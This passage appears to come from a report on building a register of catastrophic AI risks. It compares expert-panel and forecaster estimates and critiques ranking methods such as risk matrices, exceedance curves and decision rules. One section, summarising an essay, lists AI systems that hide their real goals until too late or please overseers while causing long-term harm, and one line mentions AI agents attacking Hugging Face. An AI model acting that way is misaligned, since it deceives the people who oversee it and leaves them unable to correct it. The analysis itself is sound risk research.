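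Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but probably also made it easier to leave them unchanged. The paper's main text gives the final estimates but no figures for how much they changed between rounds. The data are public, so someone could check how much the discussion changed people's minds.

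Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The team invited 826 people, drawn from its own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, for which the response rate is unknown. Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79 percent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Only nine participants worked at frontier AI companies.

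### What the panel estimated

For each risk, participants spread 100 points over the five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios for 2025 to 2030. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity on the scale from 1 to 5.

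| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
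| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

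Nobody told the participants what the mitigations were, so each imagined a different package, and the mitigation figures are not suitable for use as residual risk in a register. The risks that started highest also tended to fall furthest, which might mean that they are easier to reduce or only that they had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish these explanations, and they did not ask which measures would work.

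The panel gave most responsibility for acting on AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which helps narrow down who should be responsible for each risk on a list. It judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

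The top four risks are within 0.02 points of each other on a five-point scale, so their order means almost nothing. Their intervals for catastrophe also overlap heavily. Those intervals estimate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they do not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

Average severity is also a poor guide to catastrophes. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm, which means up to 99 deaths, and another has an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have an average severity of 3.0. Sorting the panel's results by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order. AI misalignment is not in the top five by average severity, but the panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17 percent, well above that of false information.

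The categories overlap too. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is arguably more a cause of other harms on the list than a harm itself, since a race between developers does damage by leading them to release unsafe systems.

Because of this overlap, the figures cannot be added together to get a total risk. Eighteen independent risks at 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If every category described the same event, the chance would be 21.5 percent, the figure for the most likely category. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely.

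A bigger problem is that the threshold for catastrophe mixes different harms. Treating 1 million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equivalent values a life at $100,000, and a total surveillance state qualifies without any deaths. In its published instructions, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told participants to use the highest level any type of harm reached. So the 21.5 percent is the chance of reaching at least one of ten very different thresholds, and nobody can tell how much of it involves mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless reported a "one-in-five chance" of AI developing dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions".

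The question also did not require the harm to come from a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would pass $100 billion. A participant who blamed AI for most of those losses could have counted their total as a catastrophe, even if nobody would have noticed it as one.

It was also unclear what to compare AI with. One participant described a formula for kidney function that overestimates how healthy some patients' kidneys are, so they miss out on transplants and may die. The count could include all those deaths, or only those beyond the number expected with the likely alternative, an expensive blood test that some of the same patients couldn't get. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much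 if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. The choice of comparison matters most for environmental harm. A 12 percent chance that AI alone causes continental devastation by 2030 is hard to believe, so some participants were probably counting wider environmental damage or cumulative costs.

Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 120 for dangerous capabilities. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so a different group rated each risk, and people may choose a field because it worries them. Still, participants claimed broad expertise, averaging about eight of the 24 risks each.

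The team also asked everyone to pick up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6). If people had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent, so the top concern was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

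Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization still rank near the top on every measure, so anyone who left them out of a risk register would need a good reason.

### What forecasters estimate

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities that someone can later score. Many tournaments include superforecasters, people who predicted unusually well on earlier questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts tried to persuade each other about long-term dangers. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave a 0.01 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They put the chance of extinction at 0.0001 percent.

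In October 2024, Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that various dangers would kill more than 1 million people in any one of the next ten years. The group put AI at about 10 percent, behind natural pandemics (22 percent) and "the unexpected" (21 percent). One member gave a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within the decade, with a 70 percent chance of a million deaths if it arrived and 20 percent if it did not, for an overall chance of 40 percent. The group's categories overlap, so a world war fought with AI could count under both "war" and "AI".

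The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. The ninth survey, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Panelists gave forecasts under different scenarios for AI progress, including a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

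| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Samotsvety | AI kills more than 1 million people in one year | Ten years from October 2024 | About 10% |
| LEAP experts | One AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
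| Tournament superforecasters | The same | By 2030 | 0.01% |

The LEAP experts put the chance of the worst catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. They also gave about a 25 percent chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. LEAP's tenth survey covered benefits instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that members expected rapid progress to prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

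For a register, the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion may be the most useful. LEAP's superforecasters put the probability of such an event at 70 percent, higher than the experts did, while the general public put it at 35 percent. So superforecasters are not always less worried about AI than experts are. Both groups most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, which differs from the Delphi panel's emphasis.

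### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap arises because the estimates cover different events. Saeri and colleagues say their results are "broadly consistent" with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is a loose test because 2 percent and 20 percent would pass it. Samotsvety's estimate is a better comparison, since it uses the same number of deaths but leaves out financial losses and lost rights. It gives 9.7 percent over ten years, or about 5 percent over five if the risk is constant. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about four times as high, and part of that figure could reflect harm that kills nobody.

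The way people combine answers matters almost as much. Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. The group's preferred method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 9.7 percent, while the median is 13 percent and the ordinary average is 17.3 percent. A few very high answers can pull up an average but barely affect a median. Saeri and colleagues report averages, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

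The format of a question can also push answers up or down. A Delphi participant with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly, which would give catastrophe 20 percent. Most participants clearly gave it more thought, but even a few such answers would raise an average. People also naturally leave a few points in the last box, and almost nobody would enter 0.01. This may be why the estimated chance of catastrophe is at least 5 percent even for exposure to toxic content with mitigations in place. In a survey of the general public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed.

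Professional forecasters make mistakes with wording too. LEAP's first survey asked members to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of each pace. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses why these differ. Someone might give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and still predict that hardly any members will choose "rapid", because they expect slower progress and expect most members to recognise it. The institute corrected its report, as recorded in the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

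The choice of respondents matters most for the extreme outcomes. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who attend such a summit are likely to be unusually worried. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger.

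Discussion does not seem to close this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, so an average would describe neither group. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and the organisers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other.

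### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe, but many of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on 38 of these questions, across several subjects, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. This result weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts by default.

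The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Other forecasters have made the same mistake. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that users of the forecasting platform underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. About 70 percent of the final predictions beat a guess that treated all outcomes as equally likely, but they scored well below Metaculus's usual standard for numerical questions. In LEAP's fourth survey, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on a coding benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after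 the survey closed, a model reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By the eighth survey, experts and superforecasters had both raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

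If forecasters keep underestimating progress, they may also underestimate the danger. LEAP's two scenarios can be used to estimate roughly by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and counts every other outcome as slow progress. With a risk of 0.08 percent under slow progress and 1 percent under rapid progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2030 is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.17 percent. If the chance of rapid progress is really 50 percent, the risk is 0.54 percent, about three times as high. Even if rapid progress were certain, the risk would be only 1 percent. Underestimating the pace of AI could therefore make the forecasters' estimates several times too low, but correcting that error alone would not bring them near the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent.

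## By what rule should the scenarios be ranked?

People who agreed on every probability could still rank the same scenarios differently, because ranking also requires a rule for weighing a likely harm against a large one. Three invented scenarios show how much the rule matters.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths | Matrix score (likelihood × impact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
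| B | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| C | 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The scenarios rank A, B, C by likelihood and C, B, A by expected deaths. The last column uses a common five-by-five scoring grid, which gives the order B, A, C.

C's rank is the least secure because it depends on a very small probability. If that probability could be 100 times higher or lower than the central estimate, C's expected deaths range from 1,000 to 10 million. C loses first place to B if its probability is below 0.002 percent, a fifth of the central estimate. However, a wide range can also move an entry up. If every tenfold step in C's range is equally likely, its average probability is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the central estimate, because the high values contribute most to the average.

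### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Its users multiply the two scores, or colour each cell green, yellow or red. The likelihood scores for A, B and C follow the British bands that *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) used in its experiments. A score of 1 means less than 0.2 percent, 3 means 1 to 5 percent, and 4 means 5 to 25 percent.

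The matrix's top impact band has no upper limit, so B and C get the same impact score even though C kills 1,000 times as many people. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) describes the same problem in the oil industry, where a matrix might treat a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss alike.

The order also depends on where the designer draws the bands. If 1,000 deaths scored 4 for impact instead of 3, A would score 16 and overtake B. The direction of the numbering can change the order too. Of 30 oil-industry papers that JPT discusses, five gave the lowest number to the worst risks. Numbered that way, A scores 2 × 3 = 6, B scores 3 × 1 = 3, and C scores 5 × 1 = 5. The lowest score now ranks first, so the order changes from B, A, C to B, C, A.

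In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed that some of these faults are unavoidable. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proofs. If severity is on the horizontal axis, likelihood is on the vertical axis, and risk is their product, then points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can never match these curves.

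Cox's first demand is that every point in a red cell should carry more risk than every point in a green cell. This has two consequences:

1. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. The equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would leave some green points above it and some red points below it. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.
2. No cell in the bottom row can be red. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so every cell in it contains points with almost no risk.

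Cox adds two more demands. A small rise in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as a grid allows. A grid that meets all three demands must be green along the whole bottom row and left-hand column, with no red in the next row or column.

This is a serious problem for a register of unlikely catastrophes. C is in the bottom row, so it has to be green in any matrix that meets Cox's requirements, and it would have to be green even if it killed everyone.

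Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones, a matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, split into "low" and "high" at 0.5, and add up to 0.75 for each hazard. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.065 (likelihood times severity), and the matrix rates it medium because one of its scores is high. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 has a risk of 0.14, more than twice as much, but the matrix rates it low. Among A, B and C, too, the rarer events are worse.

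Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation was −0.81). The matrix put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 together in its lowest category, but it did not rank a smaller real risk above a larger one. It made that error only when the team added invented data points. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. Blood infections are a fairly easy test, though, because health agencies can count them.

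People also misread matrices. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix did not always help people more than a short text did. Readers did better when the labels showed how quickly the bands grow (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when the labels ran from 1 to 5. According to a leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, colours also biased people towards measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

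A matrix is fine as a picture to start a discussion, but a register should not take its ranking from one.

### Exceedance curves

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to reducing a risk to probability times consequence, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They define risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. An analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and keeps a running total of their probabilities, starting with the worst. These totals form an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that the harm will reach or exceed each level of severity.

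| Deaths | Chance of at least this many | If C's probability is 100 times lower or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.01% | 12.0% to 13.0% |
| 1 million | 2.01% | 2.0% to 3.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.0001% to 1% |

The sums assume that only one of the scenarios can happen. If they were independent, the first figure would be 11.8 percent.

The last column shows where the uncertainty is. Disagreement about C hardly matters to planners concerned with events that kill at least 1,000 people, but it is the only disagreement that matters to those concerned with a billion deaths. Engineers often draw this uncertainty as several curves. The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), about an American nuclear waste site, recommends plotting the average with the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. When the harm is deaths, engineers call the graph an FN curve. They usually give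 both axes logarithmic scales to compare what TU Delft's *Risk Curve* calls "a wide range of scenarios" on one page.

If one entry's curve is above another's at every death toll, the first entry is worse under any rule that prefers fewer deaths. If the curves cross, someone has to decide how much more a large event matters. One way is to draw a limit on the graph and see which entries exceed it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes such limits for advanced AI models. A limit that allows a tenth of the probability for each tenfold rise in deaths treats entries with equal expected deaths alike. A steeper limit treats one event with a million deaths as worse than 1,000 events with 1,000 deaths each.

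### When the worst cases decide the total

C accounts for 83 percent of the expected deaths in the example, although it is 200 times less likely than B. This is typical of heavy-tailed harms, whose probability falls slowly as their size grows. If events become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, those that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people contribute as much to the expected total as those that kill 100 million to a billion. If events become only five times rarer, each tenfold range of deaths contributes twice as much as the one below it, and the total depends mostly on the largest event thought possible.

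*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses how sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour could produce heavy-tailed harm. This possibility is theoretical because there is very little data on AI catastrophes of any size.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took the problem further with what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people today should give up to have a little more in the future:

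> E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

Here M is the value today of one extra unit of future consumption, E means the expected value, β is the weight people give to the future, η is how strongly they dislike risk, and Y is the growth in consumption. If consumption collapses, Y is a large negative number and M is enormous, because an extra meal matters far more to someone who is starving. The argument then goes as follows:

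1. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, collapses are so rare that E[M] is finite.
2. In practice people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing for every spread it might have turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. The probability of a collapse of size y now shrinks only as fast as y^−(n+k), where k stands for prior knowledge.
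3. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially with the size of the collapse. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power of y, so E[M] is infinite however large n is.

Weitzman then sets a floor on consumption, below which civilisation ends. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of that outcome. With η = 2, valuing survival at 100 times a year's consumption puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at 0.1 percent. E[M] is now finite, but it grows without limit as the value of survival rises, and Weitzman thinks nobody can know that value to better than a factor of about ten. Cutting off the tail somewhere else would also require an arbitrary choice.

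William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very special assumptions. The tail must be heavy relative to people's dislike of risk, and the formula must treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. Society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as health economists do with individual deaths. He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may have no effect on what people should do.

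Weitzman (2011) told critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in a decision. That seems right, and a register's compilers also have to decide which possibilities should count.

Nordhaus offers a practical test for deciding how rare an event to plan for. A town that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years can repeat its analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the best building rules stop changing, the town can ignore anything rarer. If they keep changing, there is no natural place to stop. People ranking AI scenarios can do the same by adding rarer and rarer versions of each scenario. If the ranking never settles, they should publish the point where they stopped.

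### Counting future generations

Deaths among people now alive cannot exceed about 8 billion, so expected deaths are always finite. Counting people who might live later removes this limit. Suppose that scenario C, if it happens, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and preventing a trillion future lives. The expected loss of future lives is 0.0001 × 0.001 × 1 trillion, or 100,000, which equals C's expected deaths. If extinction would instead prevent a thousand trillion future lives, the expected loss is 100 million, and C ranks far above everything else on the list.

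The argument for counting future people who would never exist if a catastrophe happened is that suffering and happiness matter equally whenever they occur. One objection is that people who never exist are not harmed by not existing. Another is that nobody can estimate how many there would be, yet that number would decide the ranking. Discounting gives future lives less weight the later they occur. At 1 percent a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, which many philosophers find hard to justify.

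Governments can often avoid the dispute over how much future generations should count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on their own survival, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the paper's cases, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. The result depends on how well the spending works, which is the hardest part to know.

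Attitudes to risk also make a large difference. In slides on the same subject, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The answer is 33 percent for people with a mild dislike of risk and 2 percent or less for people with a stronger one. If AI also halved death rates, people with the stronger dislike would accept about 25 percent. Answers that vary this much are a poor basis for a single official ranking.

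A register can rank scenarios by expected deaths among people now alive and list each one's chance of causing extinction in a separate column. Readers can then give future generations whatever weight they think right.

### Pascal's mugging

If severity has no limit, someone can move a scenario to the top of the list just by describing it as worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill 10³⁰ people unless you hand over $5. Even if you give the threat only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being real, the expected harm is 10 billion deaths, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would require you to pay. If you refuse, the stranger can threaten to kill more people.

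There are several replies, and each has a cost:

- **Put a ceiling on severity.** This stops the mugger from raising the stakes forever. But close to the ceiling, the rule hardly distinguishes a terrible outcome from one that is many times worse.
- **Ignore probabilities below some threshold.** This is simple, but people can evade it by splitting scenarios. If a register ignored anything below 0.005 percent, C would stay on the list at 0.01 percent, yet ten regional versions at 0.001 percent each would all disappear.
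- **Lower the probability as the claimed harm rises.** Very few people are ever in a position to affect 10³⁰ others, so such a claim should start with a tiny probability. However, a strict version would make it almost impossible for evidence to convince anyone of a real danger on that scale.
- **Look for the opposite possibility.** Paying the mugger might encourage more threats, or anger someone with equal powers. This works when there is no evidence either way, but fails as soon as there is a little evidence for one side.

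People buy insurance and design buildings against risks as small as C's 1 in 10,000, and many experts give much higher probabilities for AI catastrophes. Concern about a scenario like C is therefore not a Pascal's mugging, though critics sometimes apply that label to all concern about AI catastrophe. The label fits better when a scenario's rank depends on a probability of one in a trillion, since nobody can tell that apart from one in a quadrillion.

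The best way to protect a register is to ask for evidence about at least one step of each scenario, and to avoid raising an entry's rank when only its claimed severity has grown.

### Rules that do not need probabilities

When people cannot agree on probabilities at all, they can use rules that work without them. These rules are for choosing between actions, so suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes, which all cost the same. Suppose also that at most one of the scenarios will happen.

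| Programme | Lives saved if A happens | If B happens | If C happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Against B | 0 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Against C | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst case. The worst case is always C, and only the programme against C improves it, from 1 billion deaths to 999.9 million, so maximin favours that programme. The main objection is that maximin ignores probability. Following it would mean giving up 900,000 lives in a fairly plausible disaster to save 100,000 in a very unlikely one.

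**Minimax regret** means choosing the option with the smallest possible worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one would have. If a government funds the programme against B and then suffers C, it has missed the chance to save 100,000 people. If it funds either of the other programmes and suffers B, it has missed the chance to save 900,000. The rule therefore favours the programme against B.

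Adding an option can change how this rule orders the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes a fourth programme that would save 50 million people in C. The largest regret rises to 50 million for the programme against B and to 49.9 million for the old programme against C. The old programme against C now ranks above the one against B, although neither has changed.

**Precaution against catastrophe** gives priority to any plausible scenario above a certain severity, whatever its probability. With a threshold of 1 million deaths, B and C both come before A. The main objection is that precautions can also cause catastrophes. Permanent mass surveillance might prevent a biological attack but make a lasting tyranny more likely, in which case the rule both requires and forbids it. Deciding which scenarios are "plausible" also means judging their probability, but without a number that anyone can check.

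None of these rules should determine the main ranking. Minimax regret helps find measures that people would not regret much under any estimate. Maximin is more useful as a reminder to look at the worst case, and precaution makes most sense when the measure is cheap and easy to reverse.

### Harms that deaths do not measure

A small group could use AI to take permanent control of a country of 50 million people while killing almost nobody. A ranking by expected deaths would put this scenario last. Kaplan and Garrick allow for such cases by recording each kind of damage separately, which turns the exceedance curve into a surface. This is accurate, but few people could rank scenarios by comparing their surfaces.

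Martin uses a simpler method, scoring each misuse scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and again for the chance that it ends in existential catastrophe. War ranks as the biggest threat. Lasting totalitarianism is more severe than gradual decay but less plausible. Martin says the scores are based on intuition and meant only to show what deserves more research.

Multi-criteria ranking scores each scenario on several kinds of harm, gives each kind a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. The scores below compare the tyranny with scenario B on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

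| Criterion | B | Tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 60 | 5 |
| Loss of freedom | 20 | 90 |
| Difficulty of recovery | 30 | 90 |

If deaths get 60 percent of the weight and the other two criteria get 20 percent each, B scores 46 and the tyranny 39. If deaths get 40 percent and the others 30 percent each, B scores 39 and the tyranny 56. B ranks as more severe only if deaths carry more than about 54 percent of the weight. These totals measure only severity, so the ranking must then account for likelihood.

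The main objection is that the weights are moral judgements that look like measurements. Criteria can also overlap, so the method may count some of the same harm twice. For example, a tyranny is hard to recover from partly because people have lost the freedom to resist it. It helps to ask people about specific trade-offs, such as how many deaths would be as bad as ten years without elections, instead of how "important" freedom is.

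Another approach is to count years of life. If the tyranny lasts 40 years, people spend a total of 2 billion years under it. A million deaths that each take away 40 years add up to 40 million lost years. The two are equally bad if a year under the tyranny is 2 percent worse than a free one. Many people would say it is much worse than that, so they should rank the tyranny higher in severity. This calculation is easier to argue about than a set of weights because only one number is disputed, but it leaves out effects such as the harm to people in other countries.

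### Ranking by what effort would achieve

Acting against the largest danger does not always save the most lives. In the programme table, the programme against B saves 18,000 expected lives (2 percent of 900,000), the one against A saves 100, and the one against C saves 10. Ranked by expected lives saved, the order is B, A, C, even though C has the most expected deaths.

This is the most useful ranking for someone with a budget, but it needs the most information and depends on what people currently know how to do. A programme that saved 1 percent of C's victims would save 1,000 expected lives at the central estimate, and 100,000 if C's probability were 100 times higher. Research into better measures against C might therefore be worth more than anything in the table.

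*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that funding measures in order of rank can waste money when their benefits are uncertain but linked. Suppose any one of three safeguards would stop an attack if it worked. Two of them each have a 50 percent chance of working, but they rely on the same untested assumption, so they work or fail together. The third has a 40 percent chance and is independent. Someone with money for two safeguards who buys the two highest-ranked has a 50 percent chance of stopping the attack. Buying one of those and the third raises the chance to 70 percent. Cox recommends choosing a whole portfolio of measures at once, so a register should record which measures depend on the same assumptions.

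### Ranking by how avoidable the failure would be

*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* asks how foolish humanity would look if it failed to prevent each of five AI disasters. It starts with the most embarrassing:

1. Someone uses an AI model to carry out a catastrophic attack.
2. A model imitates a dangerous person and does what that person would do.
3. People hand over control to systems that please their overseers in the short term but have harmful long-term effects.
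4. A system hides its real goals until it is too late to stop it.
5. A system suddenly improves so much that good safeguards stop working.

The first two rank highest because developers already know about them and are working on them. The essay compares the third to climate change, as a failure caused by short-term thinking and poor coordination. People could make a decent excuse for the fourth, since they might have seen no strong evidence of it, and an even better one for the fifth.

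The essay's main point is that obvious mistakes still happen when many people can make them. If 50 developers each have a 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model carelessly, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. An estimate based on what a typical developer would do could miss this risk.

The order is subjective, and the essay does not call for solving the problems in that order. It also anticipates the criticism that easy problems distract from hard ones that will kill everyone anyway, and replies that a tightrope walker should still check the knots before worrying about the drop. This is a good reason to make sure known fixes are in place, but embarrassment does not measure how likely or severe a disaster is. A register could include a yes-or-no field for whether a known, affordable fix is missing, and use it to choose between entries that are otherwise close.

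### What the register should publish

Publishing the order under each rule, as in this table for A, B and C, is better than publishing a single numbered list, which would hide most of these choices.

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | A, B, C |
| Expected deaths | C, B, A |
| Expected deaths, if C is 100 times less likely | B, C, A |
| Five-by-five matrix | B, A, C |
| Maximin | C, then A and B equal |
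| Minimax regret | B, then A and C equal |
| Precaution above a limit of 1 million deaths | B and C equal, then A |
| Expected lives saved at equal cost | B, A, C |

B ranks first or second under every rule, though it ties with A for second under maximin. This consistency is a better reason to work on B than its rank under any single rule. C ranges from first to last depending on the rule, so readers should find out why before acting on either ranking.

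Each entry's rank also needs a range. A computer can draw a probability from each entry's range, sort the list, and repeat thousands of times. If every tenfold step in C's range is equally likely, and the figures for A and B are fixed, C ranks first by expected deaths in about two thirds of the draws and second in the rest, so "first or second" describes its rank more accurately than "first". For the same reason, the register should include an exceedance curve, with a note that the curve leaves out the "unlisted" entry.

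The main list can then use three tiers based on what people should do next:

- **Fund measures now.** The expected harm is high across most of the range, and a known measure would reduce it substantially. B belongs here.
- **Pay for research.** The scenario might be among the worst, but its probability is very uncertain or nobody has a good measure against it. C belongs here.
- **Use ordinary emergency planning.** The harm is serious, but existing services could deal with most of it. A belongs here, unless a cheap fix is missing.

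The compilers should list entries within a tier alphabetically, so that nobody mistakes a tiny difference in score for a reason to fund one before another. They should also name whoever chose the weights and limits. AI specialists can estimate how likely a tyranny is, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths it should count as equal to.

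## How do national risk registers treat AI?

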